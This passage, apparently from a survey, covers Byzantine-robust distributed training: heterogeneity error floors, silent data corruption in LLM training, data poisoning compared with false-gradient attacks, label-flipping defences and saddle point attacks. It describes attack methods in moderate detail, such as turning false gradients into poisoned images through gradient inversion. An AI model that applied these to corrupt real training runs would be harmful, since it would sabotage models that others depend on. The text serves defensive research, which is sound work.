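average of ‖∇fᵢ − ∇f‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f‖²

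G covers the disagreement between workers that remains where the overall gradient is zero, and B covers the disagreement that grows with that gradient. For example, if two workers have the losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², their gradients always differ from the mean by 1, so G = 1 and B = 0. If the losses are ½w² and (3/2)w², both have their minimum at w = 0, but their gradients are w and 3w. Each differs from the mean, 2w, by half the mean's size, so G = 0 and B = 1/2.

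Ruan and colleagues proved that, after T steps of SGD with a (b, κ)-robust aggregator, the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

(a part that shrinks like 1/√T) + κG²/(1 − κB²) + κσ²/(1 − κB²)

where σ² now bounds the variance of a worker's gradient from batch sampling. The last two terms form the error floor.

Local momentum reduces the noise term. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients, m ← βm + (1 − β)g, and sends m in place of g. With β = 0.9, the noise in m has about one nineteenth of the variance of the noise in a single gradient, which makes a false gradient harder to disguise as noise. A fixed β doesn't remove the noise term entirely, but in the proof β approaches 1 as the step size shrinks, and the term disappears. Heterogeneity remains, because a hospital with unusual patients has an unusual gradient at every step, and averaging over time preserves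 that difference.

Ruan and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They first trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers and no attackers. When the workers' data differed greatly and the batches were large, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules performed worse than plain averaging. When the data were similar and each batch held one example, momentum nearly closed the gap. Four attackers then used "a little is enough" and two simpler attacks, with data that were noisy and differed between workers. Momentum helped in every case, but the robust rules still performed worse than averaging over the honest workers alone. The pattern was the same for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

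The momentum proof makes the strong assumption that κB² is below 1/56. With four attackers among 20 workers, κ is at least 1/3, so B² must be below about 0.054. The proof then covers only workers whose gradients differ from the overall gradient by less than about 23% of its length, apart from the constant part G.

### A loss that moves its own minimum

To show that the heterogeneity term can't be improved, Ruan and colleagues built an example with two workers and one weight x:

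- f₁(x) = ½(μ + δ)x² + εx
- f₂(x) = ½(μ − δ)x² − εx

The average is ½μx², which has its minimum at 0. The gradients are μx + (δx + ε) and μx − (δx + ε), so each differs from the mean by δx + ε. An aggregator with a given κ may be wrong by √κ times that amount. Suppose it always errs in the same direction and outputs

μx − √κ(δx + ε) = (μ − √κδ)x − √κε

This is exactly the gradient of another parabola, whose minimum lies at x = √κε/(μ − √κδ). Gradient descent goes there and stops.

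Setting δ = √3Bμ/2 and ε = G/2 satisfies the heterogeneity condition. With μ = G = B = 1 and κ = 1/3, the aggregator outputs 0.5x − 0.289, so training settles at x = 0.577 instead of 0. The true squared gradient there is 1/3, and the formula κG²/(1 − κB²) gives 1/2. Momentum changes the path but not the end point.

Neither worker in this example is Byzantine, so the whole error comes from the aggregator, which does as badly as its κ permits. The example proves that no better guarantee can follow from κ alone, but a particular rule may do better than its κ guarantees. The upper and lower bounds match only up to constant factors, which can be large. With B = 0, the momentum proof gives a floor of 56κG², while the example reaches κG²/4.

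### The breakdown point

A separate bound, which Gaucher and colleagues take from earlier work, applies to every distributed algorithm. Some problems leave a squared gradient of at least

(G²/4) · b/(n − (2 + B²)b)

The denominator reaches zero at the breakdown point, b/n = 1/(2 + B²), beyond which no algorithm can guarantee anything. If κ takes its smallest possible value, b/(n − 2b), then κ/(1 − κB²) equals b/(n − (2 + B²)b), so the best aggregator would come within a constant factor of this limit.

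The next table gives the limits for 20 workers. The last column shows the value of B² at which that number of attackers reaches the breakdown point.

| Byzantine workers | Share | Smallest possible κ | B² at breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.056 | 18 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.125 | 8 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.333 | 3 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 40% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 45% | 4.5 | 0.22 |

The familiar claim that a system tolerates any minority of attackers therefore holds only when B = 0. Real rules reach their limit at a smaller B. The guarantee for gradient descent requires κB² < 1, so with four attackers, a rule with κ = 1 needs B² below 1 rather than below 3.

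B can be large even for simple losses. If every worker's loss is convex with curvature at most L, and the average loss has curvature at least μ, then B² can be as high as 2(L/μ − 1). For L/μ = 100, B² can reach 198, which lowers the breakdown point to 1 in 200.

### Faster optimisers under attack

Gaucher and colleagues treat the server's output as an inexact gradient whose squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖∇f‖², so they can reuse theorems about gradient descent with errors of any origin. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number L/μ, whereas accelerated methods need a number proportional to its square root, or about 100 steps instead of 10,000 when L/μ = 10,000. Their accelerated method reaches an error floor of the same order as gradient descent's, provided κB² is below roughly √(μ/L). Earlier analyses required a stricter bound of roughly μ/L.

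The accelerated method is somewhat less robust than gradient descent. In the worst case for B, ignoring constants, gradient descent tolerates a Byzantine share of about μ/L, and the accelerated method tolerates a share smaller by a factor of √(L/μ). In tests with logistic regression on MNIST, the accelerated methods trained much faster than gradient descent but failed with fewer attackers. The theory covers convex losses, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

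*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that has worked well for language models. Muon replaces the momentum of each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix, so the step has equal length in every direction of the matrix. In the robust version, workers send their momentum to the server, which combines it with a robust aggregator and then orthogonalises the result. Attackers can still change the direction of the step, but orthogonalisation prevents them from making it longer.

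The guarantee again includes an error floor caused by heterogeneity. Malinovsky and colleagues measure distances rather than squared distances, and the factor for the aggregator's error then can't in general fall below one half, however few workers attack, so having fewer attackers does not necessarily improve this bound. In their experiments, which included image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a language model with 38 million parameters trained on short stories, Muon did better under attack than the versions of SGD they tried.

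All these theorems bound the honest workers' gradient or training loss, but not accuracy on new data. The gradient can be small at a bad global minimum like those Liu and colleagues reached, or even at a saddle point where the training loss is still high. Ruan and colleagues do bound the loss, but only under an extra condition that makes every stationary point a global minimum. A high error floor may not hurt accuracy much, though, because a classifier's predictions can stay the same despite a fair amount of error in its weights.

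### Errors that nobody sends on purpose

Faulty hardware can also make a worker Byzantine. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without signalling an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini.

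Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both, using software that fixes the order of every operation. Healthy machines produce identical results under this setup, so any difference comes from the fault. To isolate the error in a single step, the researchers copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every update. The largest gradient error across all machines and steps was 5.1% of the gradient's length.

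Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate while training a model of the same design as Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps. The loss curves were nearly identical to the one from a healthy machine, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. One machine made no errors until step 450, and its weights then began to drift quickly. The weights on most machines drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then causes the weights to drift further.

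They also conclude that the models were heading for different minima. The drift alone is weak evidence for that, since the step size was still rising for the first 2,000 of the 2,500 steps, and no model was close to a minimum. Models with different weights can also be equally accurate. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. Apart from one failure, the faulty machines' models gave different answers from it on at most 6.2% of questions, while shuffling the training data differently changed 6.7% of answers.

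The exception scored 0% on CosmosQA. Its training loss jumped too close to the end of training for it to recover. Two other machines had similar jumps midway through training and finished with normal accuracy. The machine that produced the failed model did well on other tasks, scoring 84.7% on OpenBookQA against 83.8% for the healthy machine. A single fault can therefore do no harm or ruin the model, depending on when it occurs and what the model is learning.

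Faulty machines are hard to obtain, so other researchers simulate the errors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) finds that the effect depends on which bit of a number changes and in which operation. In *TrainSDC* (2026), Xia, Xu and colleagues compared errors in different parts of small language models. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, did the most lasting damage but barely disturbed the loss at first. Errors in most other parts caused larger jumps in the loss, which later training mostly repaired.

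In a harsher test, they injected 813 faults, far more than real hardware would produce, over about 800 steps into models with 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters. Unprotected training broke down when each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers. With ten numbers corrupted per fault, training finished, but perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 4.0 for one model and 5.4 for the other.

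A robust aggregator may not detect errors like those on Ma and colleagues' machines, since an error of 5% of a gradient's length can easily be smaller than the normal differences between honest workers' gradients. Ma and colleagues also tried checksums on the matrix multiplications, but these raised few or no alarms on all but one of the faulty machines. They recommend repeating some of the computation on a spare set of machines and comparing the results. Xia and colleagues recompute only the queries and keys, and for most other parts compare each machine's signals with the median of the others. They also rescale the gradients to make flipped bits less harmful. Together, these measures kept the rise in perplexity below 0.2 in the harsher test and slowed training by 1.7% for one model and 6.8% for the other.

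## What flipped labels can achieve compared with false gradients

A Byzantine worker can send the server any vector, but an attacker who controls only data has to find examples or labels whose correctly computed gradients harm training. How much this restriction weakens the attacker depends on the model, how often the attacker may act, and how much the honest workers' data differ.

### Four nested sets of gradients

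Bouaziz and colleagues compare attackers by the gradients each can produce at the current weights. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi add a fourth set for label flipping. Each set contains the next:

- **False gradients:** any vector with one number per weight.
- **Arbitrary data:** the gradient of any input and label, even an "image" with impossible pixel values.
- **Valid data:** the gradient of any input in the permitted format, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.
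- **Relabelled data:** the gradients that existing examples produce under other labels.

With two classes, an attacker who can flip m labels can produce at most 2^m different gradients, which is 1,024 for 10 labels and about a million for 20.

The loss function determines how much the attacker gives up by using data instead of false gradients. In least-squares regression, the attacker gives up nothing if inputs are unrestricted. To produce any vector g as the gradient (w·x − y)x, the attacker submits the input x = g with the label y = w·g − 1. In logistic regression without a threshold, a single example can produce g only if w·g is at least −0.278, because of the same limit on outward pushes that restricts gradient cancelling.

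Neural networks restrict the attacker much more. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, while the convolutional network that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked has 1.6 million weights, or about 520 for every number in the image. Matching an arbitrary gradient exactly would generally take at least 521 poisoned images in the same batch, and might still be impossible. But the attacker only needs a gradient that pushes training in a harmful direction.

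### When poisoned data can match any gradient attack

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that the two kinds of attack can reach the same models in a class of convex problems. The setting is personalised federated learning, in which each user trains a local model and the server keeps a global one. Training minimises the users' losses plus a penalty on the distance between each local model and the global one. Each user sends the server the gradient of their own penalty.

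The theorem says that a user can steer the global model to chosen target weights with false gradients if and only if the same user can bring it as close to the target as desired with poisoned data. It assumes that:

- every user's loss is convex and the step size is constant;
- the false gradients settle down to a fixed vector;
- a user who submits enough examples labelled by some model ends up with a local model close to that one, whatever the other users submit.

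Farhadkhani and colleagues call the last condition local PAC* learning and prove that it holds for linear and logistic regression. The proof of equivalence replaces the false gradients with a fixed false local model, then replaces that model with data it has labelled.

For example, suppose nine honest users have so much data that their local weights stay at 0, and the penalty is the squared distance. The global weight is then the average of the ten local weights. An attacker who wants a global weight of 1 needs a local weight of 10, and can get it by submitting many examples labelled by a model with a weight of 10.

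The equivalence applies to where training ends, not to how much data the attacker needs or how suspicious that data looks. In linear regression a single example is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number, so a simple check for outliers could catch it. With inputs of ordinary size, the attacker needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of users.

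Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with ten honest users, who held 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the global model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. At each step, the attacker estimated the other users' combined gradient from the last change in the global model, then sent a vector that cancelled it and moved the model towards the target. The researchers converted this attack into 2,000 labelled images, equal to 3.3% of the honest data, and the global model learned the false labels. The images lay close to the boundaries between classes, where a label gives the most information about the boundary's position. However, some of the images had impossible pixel values, and an equally effective attack with valid values needed far more images. The gradient attack failed when the penalty used the distance instead of its square, because this limits the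 length of the gradient any user can send.

Because of the equivalence, known limits on defences against gradient attacks also apply to data poisoning. If F of N users are attackers, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest average stays below F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models. With two attackers among ten users, the factor is 1/4.

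The theorem applies to a neural network's last layer if the other layers stay fixed and the attacker can create inputs that those layers turn into the required numbers. It doesn't cover whole networks, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the predictions, so no amount of data can determine which weights a user wants.

### Turning a false gradient into images

Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could also ruin a whole neural network. They borrowed gradient inversion, a technique that privacy researchers use to reconstruct private training images from the gradients those images produced. In a privacy attack a matching image must exist, but a false gradient may have none. At every training step, the attacker:

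1. estimates the honest gradient at the current weights;
2. chooses a false gradient;
3. adjusts a set of images until their average gradient is as close as possible to the desired one, moving any invalid pixel back into range;
4. adds the images to the batch, and the training program computes their gradients correctly.

They tried three false gradients. One reversed the direction of the step, one made it perpendicular to the honest gradient, and the third was "a little is enough", whose size they tuned to the server's rule. The server used SGD or Adam with a plain average, or SGD with Multi-Krum, which averages the vectors that Krum ranks best. They ran each setting four times on CIFAR-10.

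When the attacker sent the false gradients directly, all three attacks at 1% reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, under a plain average with either optimiser. Poisoned images were less reliable. At 1%, only "a little is enough" did severe damage under SGD, where three of its four runs diverged. All the images in those runs had valid pixel values. The other two attacks did little more than slow training.

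Multi-Krum gave only partial protection. When it was set to tolerate 10% attackers and 5% of each batch was poisoned, it accepted 91% of the images from the "a little is enough" attack but fewer than 0.1% of those from the other two attacks. Accuracy fell sharply under "a little is enough".

Adam rescales the gradients, which prevented the sudden divergence seen with SGD, but the attacker could still slow training. The clean network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, after four epochs. A network trained with 20% of each batch poisoned by the reversal attack needed 34 epochs to reach 61.2%. A small vision transformer trained with Adam was also vulnerable, but only when a larger share of the data was poisoned. The attack on the convolutional network weakened when each poisoned image had to stay very close to a real one, and keeping the weights from the best epoch limited the damage.

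The attacker recomputes the poison at every step, so 1% here means 1% of every batch rather than 1% of a fixed data set. Over 50 epochs, the attacker creates about one new poisoned image for every two clean images in the training set, and tailors each one to weights that exist for a single step. Someone who posts images online before training starts can't do this, though a participant in federated learning comes much closer. Giving data attackers as many attempts as gradient attackers closes much of the gap between them, but the unsuccessful runs show that some of it remains.

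### Why mislabelled data can favour the plain average

Robust aggregators guard against vectors of any size, but an attacker who can only change labels can't produce arbitrarily large ones. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied workers who mislabel any share of their own data but otherwise follow the protocol. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the average honest gradient, and ξ the largest such distance for an honest worker. ξ is another measure of heterogeneity, based on the most unusual honest worker instead of an average over all of them.

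A is finite because a label has limited influence on the gradient. In logistic regression, the gradient (σ(w·x) − y)x is never longer than x, whichever label the attacker chooses. Peng and colleagues proved a similar bound for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes. They also measured A in small neural networks, where it stayed bounded.

If a share δ of the workers is poisoned, the plain average differs from the honest average by δ times the difference between the poisoned and honest averages, so the error is at most δA. With plain averaging, Peng and colleagues' bound on the average squared gradient falls to a floor of order δ²A² after many steps of SGD with momentum. With a robust aggregator, the floor is of order ρ²ξ², where ρ measures how far the aggregator's output can be from the honest average, relative to the distance of the farthest honest worker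 from that average. ρ is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1.

They also proved that any algorithm that can't identify the poisoned workers has a worst-case floor of at least δ²·min(A², ξ²)/8. When A is no larger than ξ, the plain average matches this bound up to a constant factor, so it is order-optimal. The next table compares the floors when A and ξ are similar. Centred clipping limits how far each message can pull the result, and FABA repeatedly drops the message furthest from the average. The last column ignores constant factors, which differ between rules.

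| Rule | Order of the error floor | Multiple of δ²ξ² at δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ²ξ² | 1 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 3.3 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 6.25 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 100 |

Robust rules do badly here because they discard gradients from honest workers whose data are unusual. Suppose ten honest workers each hold images of a different digit, and one pixel is lit only in images of the digit 7. If the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1, the worker with the 7s sends a gradient of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for the weight connecting that pixel to "7", and the other nine send 0. The plain average is −0.09, which moves the weight in the right direction. The median and the trimmed mean are both 0, so the model learns nothing from the pixel.

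Peng and colleagues tested the rules with ten workers, one of them poisoned. In one set of experiments, they trained a small neural network on MNIST and varied how much the workers' data differed and what share of the poisoned worker's labels were false. Each false label replaced a digit d with 9 − d. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. A smaller β means the workers' data differ more. LFighter is a defence that groups the workers' gradients into clusters and discards the cluster that looks poisoned.

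| β | Labels flipped by the poisoned worker | Plain average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93.7 | 92.3 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | 80% | 91.6 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 78.7 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
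| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

At β = 0.01, the plain average did best at every level of label flipping. Much of its lead existed before any attack, since the robust rules lost between 3 and 15 points on clean data. Under attack, the plain average lost 9.5 points, more than most of the other rules did. The plain average is the better choice here mainly because it doesn't discard honest data.

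The plain average also did best when each worker held images of only one class, both on MNIST and with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and it generally still did best with two or three poisoned workers. With such an extreme split, a poisoned worker has the only images of its class, so no aggregation rule could teach the model that class correctly.

### When the conclusion reverses

The plain average loses its advantage when A is much larger than ξ, which happens when honest workers have similar data and a poisoned worker flips most of its labels. With β = 0.1 and every label flipped, the average finished 11 points behind FABA and LFighter. It was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression on MNIST with data divided at random. Even at β = 0.03, LFighter won by 11 points when every label was flipped. Skew alone therefore doesn't determine which rule is best, and a server can't measure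 A directly without knowing which workers are poisoned.

The conclusion also fails if attackers can change the inputs, because A may then have no limit. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, let f of the n workers hold entirely arbitrary data but compute their gradients correctly. For some problems, every algorithm must then leave an excess loss of order

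(f/n) · ζ²/μ

where ζ² bounds the average squared difference between the honest workers' gradients and their mean, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The trimmed mean with local momentum achieves this order even against fully Byzantine workers, provided attackers stay clearly below half. In this setting, then, protection against false gradients costs no more, up to a constant factor, than protection against poisoned data alone. The proof requires a condition that makes every stationary point a global minimum, so it leaves out most neural networks.

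This bound is consistent with Peng and colleagues' bound, although it grows with f/n and theirs grows with δ². If a share δ of honest workers is at a distance ξ from the rest, the average squared difference ζ² is about δξ², so δζ² is about δ²ξ². The two analyses disagree about what an attacker can do to the data.

The 2024 paper also considers corruption spread across all the workers. If b of every honest worker's m examples are corrupt, the error gains a term of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of gradients within one worker's data. So for the same total share of bad data, a few wholly corrupted workers are a greater threat than corruption spread across all of them when there is more variation between workers than within each worker's data. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that wide access helps a label flipper more, but they studied a plain average, where it doesn't matter which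 worker sends a gradient.

A server can reasonably use the plain average for very heterogeneous data if it receives only labels or can verify that workers compute their gradients from genuine inputs. It still needs a robust aggregator if workers can send arbitrary vectors.

### Finding the clients who flip labels

A server could avoid the choice by identifying the dishonest clients (participants in federated learning) and averaging the rest. In one simple test, each client reports how often the current model agrees with its local labels. Flipped labels should produce low agreement, but an honest client whose data come mostly from difficult classes will also report low agreement.

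*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this. Each client reports how many examples it has of each class and how many of those the model classifies correctly. The server pools these counts to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, then calculates the overall accuracy each client should have given its mix of labels. If the model gets 90% of cars and 50% of cats right, a client with 20% cars and 80% cats should have an accuracy of 58%. An honest client will be close to that figure, while a client with flipped labels will usually be well below it.

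Clients can falsify these reports, so the server also compares the direction of each client's change to the last layer with the median change. It lowers its trust in suspicious clients over successive rounds and excludes those flagged six times, up to a limit of 40% of all clients.

Rahman and colleagues tested AntiFLipper on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of which swapped all their labels between pairs of classes. With moderately skewed data, accuracy reached 72.0%, compared with 44.2% for plain averaging and 69.2% for the best competing defence, which needed 100 clean examples at the server. AntiFLipper excluded all the attackers, by round 15 on average, without excluding any honest clients. It did equally well when the attackers sent false reports.

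Detecting the attackers didn't always improve the model. When they flipped only a quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper still detected every attacker, but its model was 72.1% accurate, compared with 73.6% for plain averaging. Excluding a client also discards its correctly labelled data.

Strongly skewed data caused more problems. With no attackers present, the uncorrected agreement test excluded 18.3 of the 20 honest clients on average, and accuracy fell to 16.3%. AntiFLipper excluded none, but its accuracy of 54.3% was slightly below the 57.6% of plain averaging. With eight attackers per run who reported honestly, AntiFLipper found 23 of the 24 over three runs and reached 49.1% accuracy, against 43.8% for plain averaging. LFighter did worse than plain averaging, at 41.6%, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' results.

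When the 24 attackers also lied in their reports, AntiFLipper found only one of them, and its accuracy was 43.1%, no better than plain averaging. Under strong skew, a few clients hold most of each class. If those clients are attackers, the server judges them against a standard set by their own reports. The last-layer check doesn't help either, because honest clients' updates already point in very different directions.

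## Creating false local minima with small errors in the loss or gradient

A server that can't identify the attackers can still limit how far they shift its combined gradient. If the loss is convex, a small shift only slightly changes where training stops. But if the loss has saddle points, the same shift can stop training far from any minimum, because the slope near a saddle is so gentle that a small error can cancel or reverse it.

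### Turning a saddle into a bowl

An attacker can make a saddle point look like a local minimum by adding small errors to the gradient. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) call this a saddle point attack in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. For example, the loss F = (w₁² − w₂²)/2 rises along w₁ and falls along w₂, with a saddle at the origin. Its gradient is (w₁, −w₂). Adding (0, 2w₂) turns this into (w₁, w₂), the gradient of the bowl (w₁² + w₂²)/2. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent enlarges w₂ by 10% per step without the attack. Under attack, w₂ shrinks by 10% per step and the weights settle at the saddle.

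Suppose the attacker can shift the combined gradient by at most Δ = 0.1. They can add the full 2w₂ wherever |w₂| is at most 0.05. Beyond that, they can add a shift of only 0.1, which still outweighs the true slope until |w₂| reaches 0.1. If the weights start at w₂ = 0.2, the attacker can at most halve the slope, so the weights still move away from the false minimum.

*On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proves that, without an attacker, SGD with shrinking step sizes has probability 1 of avoiding every saddle that curves downwards in some direction.

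### Why a robust aggregator is not enough

A robust aggregator such as the median keeps Δ small but can't make it zero, because honest workers compute different gradients. Yin and colleagues give two examples of what the remaining error can do.

The first example compares two losses, each with a single weight. The convex loss (w − 1)² has its minimum at 1. An attacker who can change the gradient by at most Δ = 0.1 can stop gradient descent only within 0.05 of that minimum, where the loss is at most 0.0025. The non-convex loss (w² − 1)²/4 has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. Between −0.1 and 0.1 its slope is always smaller than 0.1 in size, so the attacker can cancel it and freeze the weight at a loss of about 0.245, roughly a hundred times the worst loss in the convex case. If training starts at a random point between −1 and 1, the weight starts in this range 10% of the time.

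The second example returns to the two-weight saddle and adds a random push to the weights. With exact gradients, the push always lets the weights escape the saddle, but an attacker who can add gradient errors of up to 0.1 can prevent this whenever the push leaves |w₂| at 0.1 or less. The table gives the probability of such a push for different push sizes.

| Largest push, r | Push to a random point in the disc | Push to a random point on its edge |
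|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% |
| 1 | 13% | 6% |

Larger pushes help, but the problem gets harder with more weights. A random push of length r in d dimensions moves the weights only about r/√d along any one direction. With 10,000 weights and a single downward direction, the push moves the weights about 1% of its length in that direction.

### Escaping with larger and repeated pushes

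Yin and colleagues' algorithm, ByzantinePGD, works as follows:

1. Take ordinary steps with the robustly combined gradient until its length falls to 3Δ.
2. Move the weights to a random point within a distance r.
3. Take a limited number of further steps. If the weights travel a distance R from the point chosen in step 2, treat the old position as a saddle and return to step 1 from the new one.
4. Otherwise, go back to the old position and try another random push. After Q failures, stop and output the old position.

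Standard methods for escaping saddles also use random pushes, but smaller ones, and some of them check whether the loss has fallen. A server would have to get the loss from the workers, some of which may report false values, but it can measure how far the parameters have moved by itself. The pushes must also be unpredictable, so the proof assumes that the attackers can't predict the server's random numbers.

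The proof compares two starting points separated along the steepest downward direction. In the example above, the gap between them would grow by 10% per step with exact gradients. The attacker can shift each gradient by 0.1, which shrinks the gap by at most 0.02 per step, so a gap wider than 0.2 always grows. Two points that far apart can't both stay near the saddle, so the trap is at most 0.2 wide. ByzantinePGD sets r large enough that a push lands outside the trap at least half the time, but small enough that the loss has the same shape where it lands. The chance that ten pushes in a row all fail is then less than one in a thousand.

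At the final weights, the gradient's length is at most 4Δ. A true minimum has no negative curvature, while here the curvature in every direction is above −Δ^(2/5)·d^(1/5), ignoring constants and a logarithm, where d is the number of weights. With Δ = 0.01, the curvature bound is −0.16 for one weight and −0.63 for 1,000 weights.

However, the constants are enormous. Suppose the curvature always lies between −1 and 1 and changes at a rate of at most 1. Even for a single weight, the full bound then falls below −1 unless Δ is smaller than about 2 × 10⁻¹³, and a bound below −1 is uninformative because we already assumed the curvature is at least −1. Yin and colleagues did not try to reduce the constants, so the theorem is useful for how the guarantee scales with Δ, not for its numerical value.

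The size of Δ depends on the aggregator. For 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, with 10,000 examples each and a model of 1,000 weights, Yin and colleagues' formulas give a Δ of about 1.0 for the median, 2.0 for the trimmed mean and 0.035 for iterative filtering, which repeatedly removes outliers. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. No algorithm can guarantee a final gradient much below 0.033 in this setting, so filtering is close to the best possible.

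### A wave that no algorithm can see

Yin and colleagues also proved a limit for every algorithm that sees only gradients with errors of up to Δ. They used the loss

f(w) = Δ^(3/2) · sin(w/√Δ + s)

where the algorithm doesn't know the shift s. The slope of this wave never exceeds Δ, so an attacker can report a gradient of zero everywhere and the algorithm learns nothing about s. With Δ = 0.01, the wave is 0.001·sin(10w + s). Whatever weight the algorithm outputs, some value of s gives that point a slope of 0.007 and a curvature of −0.07.

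Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee a gradient below Δ/2 or a lowest curvature above −√Δ/2. For Δ = 0.01, the second limit is −0.05, compared with the −0.16 that ByzantinePGD achieves for one weight, ignoring constants. Yin and colleagues did not know whether a better algorithm could close this gap. Little is at stake in the example, though, because the wave's crest is only 0.002 higher than its trough.

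### Keeping a record of each worker

The wave argument assumes that the error stays at Δ no matter how long training runs. A server can do better if the workers draw fresh data at every step and the server keeps a record of what each one sent. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) builds an algorithm called SafeguardSGD on this idea.

The server adds up each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one, and permanently removes any worker whose total strays too far from the majority's. The noise in honest workers' gradients mostly cancels over time, so noise of length 1 per step adds up to only about 100 over 10,000 steps, while a steady push of 0.05 per step adds up to 500. The server then averages the remaining gradients and adds random noise to the step. Byzantine workers can avoid removal only if their pushes are too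 weak to hold the weights at a saddle.

SafeguardSGD tolerates any Byzantine share below one half. For a chosen accuracy ε, it reaches points with a gradient no longer than ε and no curvature below −√ε. For ε = 0.01, the curvature limit is −0.1 regardless of the number of weights, whereas ByzantinePGD's is −0.63 for 1,000 weights. The number of steps is of order

(δ² + 1/n) · d/ε⁴

where δ is the Byzantine share and n the number of workers. With 100 workers, the factor in brackets is 0.01 without attackers, 0.02 with ten and 0.17 with forty. Ten attackers therefore double the training time and forty multiply it by 17.

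This is still a worst-case theory, and with 1,000 weights, ε = 0.01 and ten attackers, the formula gives two billion steps. The guarantee holds at a constant fraction of the points that training visits, which may not include the last one. It also requires all honest workers to draw data from the same distribution, because differences between their data would build up just as an attack does. In Allen-Zhu and colleagues' tests on neural networks, the algorithm generally trained faster and reached higher accuracy than earlier defences.

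### Estimating the curvature as well

A server can also look for the downward direction itself. In *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing*, Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) study an adversary who inspects the training set and replaces a share η of the examples with anything. At each step, their method computes robust estimates of the gradient and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction.

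Both errors are then of order √η, and they don't grow with the number of weights as long as the spread of the honest gradients and Hessians doesn't. For η = 1%, the lowest curvature is above about −0.1, again ignoring constants. In the same setting, Li and colleagues put ByzantinePGD's limit at −(ηd)^(1/5). This is −1.6 for 1,000 weights, so it is uninformative for a loss whose curvature never falls below −1.

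The method needs about d²/η examples, because the Hessian of a model with d weights has d² entries. With η = 1%, that is 100 million examples for 1,000 weights and 10¹⁴ for a million, so the method is practical only for small models.

Li and colleagues applied the method to matrix sensing, the problem of recovering a hidden matrix from weighted sums of its entries. The matrix has low rank, meaning that it can be built from a few patterns. The adversary may falsify both the weights and the resulting sums. If the uncorrupted measurements contain no noise, the method recovers the matrix exactly. As the estimate approaches the true matrix, the uncorrupted gradients become more similar, so the next robust gradient estimate is more accurate and brings the answer closer still. But the method tolerates only a tiny η, of order 1/(κ³r³), where r is the rank and κ is at least 36. Even for rank one,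 that is at most about 1 in 47,000, ignoring constant factors.

For a d × d matrix, an algorithm with unlimited computing time would need a number of examples proportional to d instead of d². Li and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve this. They considered algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, a class that includes many gradient and spectral methods. Any such algorithm needs either exponentially many averages or averages so precise that estimating them takes nearly d² examples. The proof leaves open whether a fast algorithm of another kind could do better.

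### Small errors in the value of the loss

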